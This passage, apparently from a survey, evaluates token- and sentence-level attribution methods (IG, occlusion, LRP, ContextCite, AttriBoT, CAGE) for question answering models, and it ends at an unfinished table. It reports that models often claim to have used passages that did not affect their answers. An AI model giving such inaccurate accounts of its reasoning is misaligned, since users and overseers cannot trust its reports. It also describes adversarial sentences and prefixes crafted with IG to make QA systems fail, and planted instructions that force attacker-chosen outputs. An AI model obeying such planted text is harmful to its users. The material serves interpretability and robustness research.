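Only the first study covers all three families, and it measures plausibility on models that write their answers. It includes neither plain leave-one-out nor Shapley values. Feng and colleagues used gradients and leave-one-out on the same extractive reader to confirm that one could replace the other, rather than to find out which was more faithful. Sinha Roy and Kundu's removal test masked tokens for a BERT reader on SQuAD but compared only versions of IG.

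None of these studies uses a removal test to compare LRP with gradient or occlusion methods on an extractive reader. The closest substitute is the earlier comparison on BERT sentiment classifiers, in which LRP did better than leave-one-out and IG, but it did not test question answering.

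## Do token scores predict how a question answering model reacts to changed text?

People who see a heat map tend to expect the answer to change when a high-scoring word changes. Removal tests check this on texts with missing words, which users rarely write. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, used edits that still read as normal text. They tried to predict whether a model's answer would change, using only the scores for the original text.

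### The word "documentary"

One example comes from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The question asks whether two films are both documentaries, and a model built on RoBERTa correctly answers yes. Integrated gradients (IG) gives high scores to "documentary" in each film's description. So does DiffMask, a method that learns which tokens it can mask with little effect on the answer. A developer would probably conclude that the model compares the two descriptions.

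Ye and colleagues then replaced one or both of these words with "romance". This changed the correct answer to no, but the model still predicted yes for all three edited texts. A method that scores pairs of tokens had assigned most of the relevance to interactions with the question and little to "documentary". Its heat map looked less plausible than the other two but better indicated how the model would respond to the edits.

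A token score can mislead about the effect of replacing a word and still be correct about the effect of removing it. IG compares the full text with a baseline, such as a row of mask tokens, and "documentary" may well raise the model's score for "yes" compared with a mask. If "romance" raises it just as much, swapping the two words won't change the model's score.

### From scores to a prediction

To test this on more than one example, Ye and colleagues need a rule that turns a heat map into a yes-or-no prediction. They state a hypothesis about the model, edit the text in ways that would show whether the hypothesis is true, and run the model on the edited versions. They then compute a single number from the scores for the original text, and predict one outcome if it is above a threshold and the other if it is below. They do this for three kinds of question.

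For yes/no questions, the hypothesis is that the model compares the property the question asks about, such as the nationality of two astronauts. Each of 50 sets contains an original text and three edits that swap the property words. A high total score for those words predicts that the answer will change in at least one edit.

Bridge questions ask for a fact about something the question identifies only indirectly, such as the government position of a woman known for a particular role. A model might answer with any government position in the text, without using the rest of the question. In one case, an added sentence about Hillary Clinton changed the answer from "United States Ambassador" to "United States secretary". There are 50 sets, each with two such sentences. The score is the main part's share of the question's total importance, and a high share predicts that a distracting sentence will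 mislead the model.

In 2017, Jia and Liang created Adversarial SQuAD by adding sentences to SQuAD passages. The added sentences resemble an answer to the question but leave the right answer unchanged. The test uses 276 questions with more than three such attacks each. It measures the importance of the names and numerals in each question, and a high value predicts that the model will resist every attack on that question.

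The table gives the percentage of sets predicted correctly, followed by the AUC. The AUC is the chance, in percent, that a random set with one outcome has a higher number than a random set with the other. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and an AUC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the prediction | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
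| Reader's confidence | 64.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 65.9 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| IG | 72.0 / 75.2 | 72.0 / 77.9 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
| LIME | 72.0 / 73.6 | 74.0 / 71.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 / 70.5 | 76.0 / 75.0 | 65.9 / 68.3 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 / 60.2 | 68.0 / 62.3 | 57.6 / 53.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 / 53.2 | 62.0 / 57.5 | 58.6 / 56.2 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 / 63.6 | 72.0 / 79.1 | 69.4 / 72.5 |
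| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0 / 87.9 | 78.0 / 81.7 | 70.0 / 72.1 |

SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to altered copies of the text, much as LIME does. Layer-wise attention attribution, which Ye and colleagues introduce, has the highest accuracy on all three tests. IG, LIME and SHAP scores help somewhat in predicting the question answering model's behaviour, but on adversarial SQuAD, IG is only 3.3 points more accurate than the model's confidence.

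The accuracies are somewhat inflated because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the best result on the same sets. On yes/no questions, for example, confidence has an AUC of 49.8, so it ranks the sets no better than chance, yet with the best threshold it predicts 64% of them correctly, 12 points more than always predicting the more common outcome. IG's accuracy of 72% is only 8 points higher than that of confidence, but its AUC of 75.2 shows that it does contain information.

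There are also few sets. The 84% and 72% on yes/no questions are 42 and 36 of 50 sets. On bridge questions, the layer-wise method got one more set right than SHAP, and its lead over SHAP, IG and ordinary attention attribution is not statistically significant.

Ye and colleagues didn't test layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or single-token occlusion. LIME and SHAP also alter the input, but they change many tokens at once, so we can't infer from their results how well single-token occlusion would have done.

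### Why score pairs of tokens?

To answer a question about a passage, a reader has to match words in the question with words in the passage. A score for each token may not show whether a model made such a match. In the Warsaw example, a match between the two "born" tokens adds 2 points, so each token gets a Shapley value of 1. Suppose a second model doesn't match anything and adds 1 point for each "born". Its Shapley values are the same. But if we change "born" in the question to "married", the first model loses 2 points and the second loses 1.

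A pairwise attribution can tell them apart. One simple version for tokens i and j is

f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

For the two "born" tokens, this gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 in the first model and zero in the second. For the two mentions of Warsaw, it gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 2 = −1, where the negative sign shows that they repeat each other. Leave-one-out gave each mention a score of zero.

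Attention attribution, by Hao and colleagues, takes its pairs from the attention links between positions instead. It applies the idea of IG to the attention weights. The weights rise together from zero to their actual values, and the score for each link is its weight times the average gradient along the way. Ye and colleagues object that the weights in later layers depend on what happens in earlier ones, so forcing them all at once may distort the gradients. Their version changes one layer at a time and lets the model compute the others as usual. For the weights A_l of layer l, the scores are

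A_l · (1/m) Σ ∂f/∂A_l at (k/m)·A_l, summed over k = 1 to m

The score for a pair of tokens is the sum over all heads and layers. As with attention weights, a link between two positions in the later layers isn't necessarily a link between the words at those positions.

Ye and colleagues conclude that scoring pairs of tokens suits reading comprehension better than scoring single tokens. Their argument about matching is sound, but their experiment supports it less than the top row of results suggests. On yes/no questions, the single-token methods IG, LIME and SHAP all beat the two pairwise methods other than layer-wise attention attribution. Switching from ordinary to layer-wise attention attribution raised accuracy from 66% to 84%. Both methods score pairs, so the gain must come from how the layer-wise method computes its scores.

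The prediction rule also makes little use of the pairs. For yes/no questions, it adds up the scores of all pairs that include a property word, whatever the other word is. "Documentary" paired with "both" in the question counts the same as "documentary" paired with a comma. A fairer test of pairs would check whether the property words interact with each other or with the matching word in the question.

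None of the methods could predict how the reader reacts to reordered paragraphs. When Ye and colleagues changed the order, the reader often changed its answer, perhaps because the answer tends to come in the first paragraph. They believe current attribution methods can't indicate such a bias. The position-aware version of LRP described above, which came out after their study, does score positions, but its tests didn't include reordered paragraphs.

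### Using scores to fool a reader

If scores show which words a model relies on, they should help someone design inputs that make it fail. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) tried this with IG on three question answering systems in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*. They scored only the words of the question, using an empty question as the baseline and leaving the image, table or passage in place.

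For text, they used a SQuAD model with an F1 score of 84.6 and the same kind of attack as Ye and colleagues. They expected an added sentence to fail if it lacked a word from the question that the model relied on. One question asks where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" has a high score. Adding a sentence that ranks Adelaide in New Zealand didn't cause a wrong answer, but adding one that ranks Adelaide in Australia did. The successful sentence was also placed at the start of the passage, which may have contributed to the result.

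In a larger test of 1,000 attacks on questions that the model had answered correctly, 508 attacks succeeded. When a noun or adjective with a high score was missing from the added sentence, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. These percentages imply groups of about 400 and 600 attacks, so a rule that predicts failure for the first group and success for the second would be right about 61% of the time. This is close to IG's 61.6% in the later study, which used a different model and a different rule. IG scores therefore give some information about which attacks will work, but not enough to rely on for a single question.

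IG was more useful for finding general weaknesses. In a system that answers questions about images, the highest-scoring words were often generic ones such as "what", "many" and "how", while nouns often scored low. Mudrakarta and colleagues used the generic words to write prefixes that don't change a question's meaning, such as "in not a lot of words", and compared them with prefixes made of words that IG scored low, such as "tell me". In the combined results, a question counts as correct only if the system gets it right with every prefix.

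| System | Original accuracy | High-scoring phrases, combined | Low-scoring phrases, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 61.1% | 19.0% | 46.9% |
| Questions about tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The low-scoring phrases serve as a control, since any odd phrase might confuse a system. For images, each group has three prefixes, so the comparison is fair. For tables, the high-scoring group has four phrases and the low-scoring group only two, which gives the first group more chances to cause a mistake. But the most harmful high-scoring phrase alone lowered accuracy on tables to 10.0%, while the most harmful low-scoring one left it at 29.5%.

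Low scores also led to correct predictions that changing a word would not change the answer. The image system answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and "symmetrical" had a low score. It gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun that usually scored low, such as "childhood", 75.6% of the originally correct answers stayed the same.

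These attacks rely on words that score high or low across many questions, which averages out errors in individual heat maps. Mudrakarta and colleagues also didn't try any other scoring method, so we can't tell from their results whether LRP or occlusion would have led to better attacks.

### Do readers use the words that a question requires?

Some edits should reverse the answer. If the question "Which film came out earlier?" becomes "Which film came out later?", a model that handles the comparison correctly has to switch its answer to the other film. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used such edits to check token scores from IG and single-token occlusion on five models, from a small BERT to RoBERTa-large.

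For comparison questions, the edits swap words such as "earlier" and "later". For coreference questions, which require working out who "he" or "she" is, 100 edits were written by hand. One passage quotes the composer Górecki saying that he had an aunt in Auschwitz. The edit adds a nephew called Mike Wazowski and makes her his aunt instead, so the answer should change from "Górecki" to "Wazowski".

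They then checked whether the scores picked out the words a careful reader would need. For comparisons, these are the comparison words in the question, and for coreference, all the expressions in the passage that refer to the relevant person. The scores and the edits "align" on an example if the model answers both versions correctly and the required words have a significantly higher average score than a set of less relevant words.

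| Reader | Comparison: F1 after edit | Comparison: IG aligned | Comparison: occlusion aligned | Coreference: F1 after edit | Coreference: IG aligned | Coreference: occlusion aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98.9 | 33.8% | 67.0% | 70.7 | 33.3% | 69.7% |
| BERT-large | 93.1 | 34.1% | 65.9% | 50.8 | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 83.8% | 69.0% | 39.2 | 21.4% | 42.9% |
| BERT-medium | 96.5 | 82.2% | 42.0% | 35.8 | 81.8% | 36.4% |
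| BERT-small | 45.3 | 86.3% | 16.3% | 29.4 | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages are presumably shares of the questions that each model answered correctly in both versions. They can't be shares of all questions, because BERT-small aligns with IG on 86.3% of comparisons, but its F1 of 45.3 means it answered fewer than half of the edited questions exactly right. For BERT-small on coreference, at most 29 of the 100 questions were answered correctly in both versions, so the coreference figures are rough.

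As the readers get larger, alignment mostly falls with IG and rises with occlusion. The strongest evidence for occlusion comes from RoBERTa-large, which nearly always reverses its answer when the comparison word changes. The word clearly matters to this reader, but IG identifies it in only about a third of cases, while occlusion does so in about two thirds. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that IG may not reliably capture the reader's reasoning.

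The opposite explanation is also possible, that IG is right and BERT-small relies too much on certain comparison words. Questions with "earlier", "first" or "older" appear 2.1 times as often in the training data as those with the other comparison words. BERT-small answers 87% of them exactly right, but only 28% of the others. Its high IG scores could then reflect a real dependence on familiar words. This might explain the result for BERT-small, but not why IG so often misses the comparison word in RoBERTa-large.

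The way they computed the scores may explain part of the disagreement. They used the length of each word's IG vector, which doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the answer. They chose this version because it produced false differences between randomly chosen groups of words in only 5.2% to 7.3% of cases, compared with 11.3% to 28.9% for the other versions of IG they tried.

Occlusion could also miss a comparison word because a reader who sees it masked might reasonably assume the most common one, "earlier". Masking "earlier" would then have no effect, so the word would get a low score even though replacing it with "later" would reverse the answer. This is the opposite of the "documentary" problem.

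A correct prediction for one edit may not carry over to another. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also replaced the comparison words with opposites that were absent from the training data, such as "more junior" for "older". RoBERTa-large's F1 score fell from 98.9 with the familiar opposites to 77.2 with the new ones, and BERT-base's fell from 91.8 to 58.1. A high score for "earlier" can show that the model uses this word, but not that it will answer correctly when another word with the opposite meaning replaces it.

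### Newer tests with language models

More recent work often tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026) measured this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using 1,204 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. They tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, once without an explanation and once with one.

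The token and sentence explanations consisted of the part of the input that a version of SHAP for generative models scored highest. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation given to the judge | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
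| The model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Knowing the most important sentence helped the judge, but knowing the most important token didn't, and giving the judge three tokens instead of one helped only slightly. However, the second question was a random one about the same passage rather than an edit of the highlighted token. Knowing that "Warsaw" mattered to one answer doesn't help much to predict how a model will answer a question about Marie Curie's husband. The test therefore shows that single tokens make poor explanations for this purpose, but it doesn't show that their scores are unfaithful.

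The result for written reasoning also doesn't prove that the reasoning describes the model well. When Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama's reasoning and asked about the other two models, the judge still gained 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model. In one of their printed examples, the reasoning covers what the second question asks about, which makes the judge's task much easier.

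Other studies test explanations that models write about themselves. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests from yes/no questions to news summaries and medical suggestions. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asked models whether they had used a given passage and checked by comparing their answers with and without it. On the FaithEval benchmark, an ordinary model claimed to have used the passage in 98% of the cases where the passage had changed its answer, but also in 65% of those where it hadn't. After training on this task, the false claims fell to between 21% and 38%. A model's own account therefore cannot safely replace token scores, but none of these studies compares the two on the same edits.

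*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) supports using realistic edits to evaluate token scores. It compared attribution methods on counterfactuals that generators wrote for language models. The results were consistent across generators, but not across ways of replacing tokens.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods can't guarantee correct predictions about changed inputs. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

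A model with a single input shows why these properties don't help. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls, passing through 1 at the input. The input scores 1 in both models, but increasing it slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the change we care about. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

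In general, suppose we want to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature changes by up to δ. We may use any rule that looks only at the scores. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's chances of recognising the first and the second behaviour, each for the model on which it does worst. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In the worst case, then, the scores are no better than guessing.

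The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value, that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes we ask about, and that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way inside this range and another way outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values, which are closer to words, but they don't write out that version.

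The result is about the worst case, which may not apply to a trained reader. IG and SHAP both predicted the reactions of Ye and colleagues' reader better than chance, with AUCs between 61 and 78. The theorem shows only that the scores can't guarantee such success without further knowledge of the model, so these results don't contradict it. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, which included no text models, IG and SHAP performed close to chance on almost all of the five tabular and three image datasets.

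The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients when changes are small enough, because the gradient describes exactly how the output responds to them. This helps little with text, since replacing "documentary" with "romance" isn't a small change. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to leave-one-out, which isn't complete, or to LRP, whose scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

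All three families also have a simpler problem with edited text. IG runs the model on points between the baseline and the original text, leave-one-out runs it on the text with a token missing, and gradients and LRP use only the original text. None of these runs normally includes the word "romance". Two models could therefore agree on every input a method uses and still react differently to the edit.

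Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of models that are sensitive to any of ten features, without false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. Testing one particular edit takes far fewer runs. Three extra runs were enough to show that the reader ignored the word "documentary".

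## Do the methods work for language models that write their own answers?

Unlike an extractive reader, which can only select words from the passage, a generative model can reword the passage, combine several documents, or ignore them all and answer from what it learned in training. Its context may be a whole article, and its answer may have several sentences that build on each other. Many researchers have therefore moved from tokens to larger units, asking which sentences, paragraphs or documents led to a statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this context attribution in *ContextCite*.

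### Keeping the answer fixed

A model might word its answer differently when part of its context is removed, and it is hard to measure how much two texts differ. Occlusion methods usually avoid this problem by keeping the original response and computing how likely the model would have been to write it from the reduced context. For each reduced context, one forward pass gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same passes can be used to explain any sentence in it. Gradient methods and LRP need a separate backward pass for each sentence being explained.

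But the fixed response can repeat evidence from the passage. Suppose a passage says where Marie Curie was born, and the model writes "She was born in Warsaw. So the answer is Warsaw." Removing the sentence about her birth from the passage might lower the probability of the first written sentence from 0.9 to 0.05, a fall of 2.9 in log-probability. The probability of the second might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, or 0.01 in log-probability, because the model can still copy "Warsaw" from its own first sentence. The passage then gets almost no credit for the sentence that states the answer.

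### ContextCite

ContextCite applies the idea of LIME to sentences:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw n random subsets of the sources, each source having an even chance of staying in.
3. Run the model on each reduced context and record the probability p of the original response, or of one statement in it.
4. Convert each p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
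5. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sources are present. The weights are the scores.

The fit uses LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

Σ (y_k − b − w·v_k)² + λ Σ |w_i|

Here v_k lists which sources are present in run k, y_k is the converted probability, and b is a constant. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which makes sense if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, even in long contexts, removing a sentence rarely changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 99 runs.

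The Warsaw formula shows how the two methods differ on repeated evidence. Suppose one sentence contains "born" and "Warsaw", another contains only "Warsaw", and the question stays intact. The score f is 3 with both sentences, 3 with the first alone, 1 with the second alone and 0 with neither. Leave-one-out gives the first sentence 2 and the second 0. A linear fit to all four cases gives the first 2.5 and the second 0.5, so the second mention receives some credit. These are the weights before LASSO shrinks them.

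Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on responses from Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, two open models from 2024. They used up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA (where the context is a whole Wikipedia article) and a set of news articles to summarise. They measured how much the response's log-probability fell after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also removed sentences at random and measured the rank correlation between the response's probability and the summed scores of the remaining sentences.

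With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and a measure of text similarity. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes only one sentence, because leave-one-out by definition picks the sentence with the largest effect. So ContextCite's lead over it must come from tests that remove several sentences. ContextCite's lead over gradient norms is weaker evidence, because ContextCite fits its weights to random removals, which one of the measures also uses.

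A test with planted text avoids this circularity because the cause of the response is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into the context that made the model give a response chosen by an attacker. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. However, an instruction that determines the whole answer is probably easier to find than a fact that the model combines with others.

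### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out as the definition of importance and try to make it affordable for large models. The score of source s_i is

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s_i)

where R is the response, Q the question and C the context. For N sources of T tokens each and a model with P parameters, the computation takes about 2PT·N(N − 1) arithmetic operations, so doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the work. AttriBoT combines several shortcuts.

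The first is to reuse computation. In a GPT-style model, the vectors at each position depend only on earlier text, so removing a source doesn't change the vectors before it. Storing those vectors halves the work in theory and made the computation about 1.6 times faster in practice.

Occlusion can also remove each paragraph in turn, keep only the highest-scoring paragraphs, and then remove their sentences one at a time. Suppose a context has 20 paragraphs of five sentences each, and four paragraphs are kept. The model then processes 20 contexts of 95 sentences and 20 of 19 sentences, or 2,280 sentences in total. Removing each of the 100 sentences in turn from the full context would require processing 9,900, about 4.3 times as many.

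Using a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response reduces computation the most. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one cuts the computation by a factor of about 70. For more accuracy, the small model can select likely sources and the large model can do the final scoring.

On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The 70B model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8B model and 0.88 with those from a 1B model. The 8B model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores in the 70B model.

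Liu and colleagues then compared AttriBoT with ContextCite, attention weights, gradient norms and text similarity on SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. They measured how well each method recovered the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. AttriBoT was the most accurate method for a given computing time, over a wide range of times, and its fastest versions were more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. At that speed, scoring the sources took about a thirtieth as long as writing the response.

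The comparison treats leave-one-out scores as correct, so it can't show whether they are faithful. ContextCite may score lower because it gives credit to repeated evidence, which leave-one-out can miss. AttriBoT's paragraph step can make this problem worse. If two paragraphs both name Warsaw, removing either changes little, so AttriBoT may discard both before scoring their sentences.

### Answers from memory

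A model may have learned Marie Curie's birthplace in training. Removing the passage might then lower the probability of "Warsaw" only from 0.99 to 0.95, a leave-one-out score of 0.04. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard such low scores as useful because they indicate that a statement did not come from the context. The researchers distinguish sources that caused a statement from sources that support it, since a passage can state the right answer without having affected the model's output.

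However, a score near zero doesn't prove that the model didn't use the passage. Memory works like a second mention of Warsaw that we can't remove. If we replace the second mention in the formula with a constant 1, the bracket equals 1 whether or not the passage names Warsaw, so leave-one-out, gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values all give the remaining mention zero. LRP might still give it credit. If the network represents the memory as a separate number m and computes r1 + m − r1·m, an equal split gives r1 half a point. That score correctly reflects the passage's part in the computation, even though the answer would have been the same without it, as the zero from leave-one-out correctly shows.

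Using a small model to explain a large one can also mislead when the large model remembers a fact that the small one doesn't. The small model may need the passage to predict "Warsaw" because it hasn't learned the birthplace. Its scores would then show the passage as important, even though the large model could have answered without it. The high correlations on HotpotQA suggest that this didn't happen often enough to change the overall pattern there, but they don't rule it out for a particular question.

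### Influence that passes through the reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before their answer, which is called chain of thought. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to study its effect with gradients in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. They computed gradient×input and gradient norms for the final answer token, with and without written reasoning, on 50 questions from each of four datasets. Their largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters.

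When the model wrote out its reasoning, the relevant words in the question had lower scores, but the scores varied less when the researchers reworded the question or had the model answer again. Wu and colleagues suggest this stability might help explain why chain of thought improves answers. The evidence is thin, because smaller scores also vary less in absolute terms, and written reasoning did not improve GPT-J's accuracy on most of the datasets. The scores could be lower simply because the method misses the question's indirect effect. If the model takes its answer from its own reasoning, the question affects the answer mostly through that reasoning, and a gradient for the final token doesn't capture this when all earlier text is held fixed.

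Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover the indirect effect with a method called CAGE. It starts with any base method that can score how much each earlier piece of text mattered to each piece the model wrote. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each written piece add up to 1. If A_ti is the resulting score of piece i for piece t, the total influence of a prompt piece p is

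T_tp = A_tp + Σ A_ti · T_ip, summed over the pieces i that the model wrote before t

Suppose the question is "In which country was Marie Curie born?" and the prompt says that she was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The model writes "She was born in Warsaw. So the answer is Poland." Invented scores for the two written sentences could look like this:

| Written sentence | Prompt: Curie's birth | Prompt: capital of Poland | Model's first sentence |
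|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw. | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| So the answer is Poland. | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The direct scores for the answer are 0.1 for the prompt's sentence about Curie's birth and 0.4 for the one about Poland, which suggests that the sentence about her birth hardly mattered. CAGE adds the influence that passed through the first sentence the model wrote. The sentence about her birth then gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the one about Poland gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

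CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show evidence against an answer. It also makes the scores add up to 1, which hides when a model answered from memory, because even tiny raw scores are scaled up to reach that total. Walker and Ewetz found that dropping these two constraints made the results worse, with scores becoming very large and changing sign as influence passed from step to step.

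One test of CAGE used MorehopQA, whose questions require facts from several texts and a further step of reasoning. One question is how many letters are between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The model has to find the film, then its director, Martha Coolidge, and count the four letters in the middle of "Martha".

The comparison covers five base methods:

- **IG** used 20 steps, with the model's end-of-sequence token as the baseline.
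- **Attention × IG** multiplied IG scores by attention weights.
- **Perturbation** replaced a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measured the fall in the output's log-probability.
- **Context length probing** altered the text in the same way but measured the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens.
- **ReAGent** replaced text with words that another language model predicted for the gap.

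The last three are occlusion methods. Walker and Ewetz ran a removal test that replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences. The table gives the area under the curve of the original output's probability for 500 questions, where lower is better. "Direct" means the base method alone.

| Base method | Llama 3 8B: direct | Llama 3 8B: CAGE | Qwen 3 8B: direct | Qwen 3 8B: CAGE |
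|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × IG | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Perturbation | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

CAGE improved every base method on both models, but the choice of base method mattered more. On Llama 3 8B, adding the graph to IG lowered the area by 0.062, while switching from IG to plain perturbation lowered it by 0.133. All three occlusion methods without the graph did better than IG with it.

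The test favours occlusion, since two of the three occlusion methods replace sentences exactly as the test does. ReAGent does not, and it still beat IG on both models. IG's baseline used the same token as the test, so a difference in how they represent missing text doesn't explain IG's poor results, though 20 steps may have been too few. Occlusion's advantage held for Qwen 3 4B but disappeared on Llama 3 3B, where IG scored 0.274 and the occlusion methods scored between 0.270 and 0.299.

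A second test ranked the methods in the opposite order. It used maths word problems to which Walker and Ewetz had added irrelevant sentences, so they knew which sentences the solution required. They measured the percentage of required sentences that received roughly an equal share of the total score. On Qwen 3 8B without the graph, this was 58% for IG and 23% for perturbation. As in ERASER, plausibility and removal tests ranked the methods differently. Walker and Ewetz did not test LRP.

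### What access does each method need?

Unlike gradients and LRP, occlusion does not require access to the model's weights. However, the methods described so far need the probability of a fixed response, which a company's interface may not provide.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Largest model in the question answering tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and IG | weights and a backward pass | Llama 3.1 70B (2024), gradient norm only |
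| LRP | weights, stored values and a rule for every operation | Mixtral 8x7B (2023) |
| ContextCite | probability of a fixed response | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) |
| AttriBoT | probability of a fixed response | Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) |
| CAGE | whatever its base method needs | Qwen 3 14B (2025) |

When AttriBoT uses a smaller model for all the scoring, it needs only the response text from the large model. The smaller model must be open and from the same family, and many closed models have no open model in their family.

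Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, designed a method for models that return only text. They collect many prompts and responses from the model they want to explain and use them to train a small network to tell genuine prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. They then train a second network to select prompt sentences for a given response sentence, so that the first network rates the selected sentences as a good match and the rest as a poor match.

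Collecting the training data for the new method, ESCI, takes about 20,000 queries, and explaining a new response then takes none. A text-only version of LIME needs up to 1,000 queries for every prompt. At that maximum, ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

Rezaee and colleagues tested faithfulness on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts, not on question answering. They gave the model only the selected facts, then only the other facts, and used another network to score how strongly each new text supported the original sentence. The table gives the difference between the two scores, where higher is better.

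| Source of the scores | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Matching words between facts and output | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The explained model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI comes close to LIME without further queries. It beat Llama's own explanations but not Gemma's, although Rezaee and colleagues report that it beats the models' own explanations. The results also depend on the measure. When they used the probability of the original sentence instead, word matching reached 0.725 on Llama and ESCI only 0.124, probably because the biographies copy much of their wording from the facts.

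On questions from HC3, a collection of everyday, medical and legal questions, ESCI's choices were checked only for agreement with the opinions of other language models. These prompts consist of the user's own sentences, such as "Explain like I'm five", and contain no passage with the answer. ESCI also never removes anything from the prompt it is explaining. It learns which sentences usually occur with which responses, so it can't directly detect whether the model answered a particular prompt from memory.

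### Asking models what they relied on

One could also ask the model to name its sources. *Did the Model Use That?* checks what models say about their sources against a form of leave-one-out that needs only text. The model answers a question once with a piece of information that points to a particular answer, then four times without it. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. It counts as not influential if the model gave a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. The paper excludes the remaining cases.

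Information is therefore "not influential" if the model would have given the same answer from memory, even if the information agrees with that answer. This is the difficult case for users, because they can see that the model agrees with a suggestion but not whether it would have given the same answer without it.

The researchers tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions that included suggestions from a user. The table shows how often five of the models named the suggestion as a basis for their answer.

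| Model | When it was influential | When it was not |
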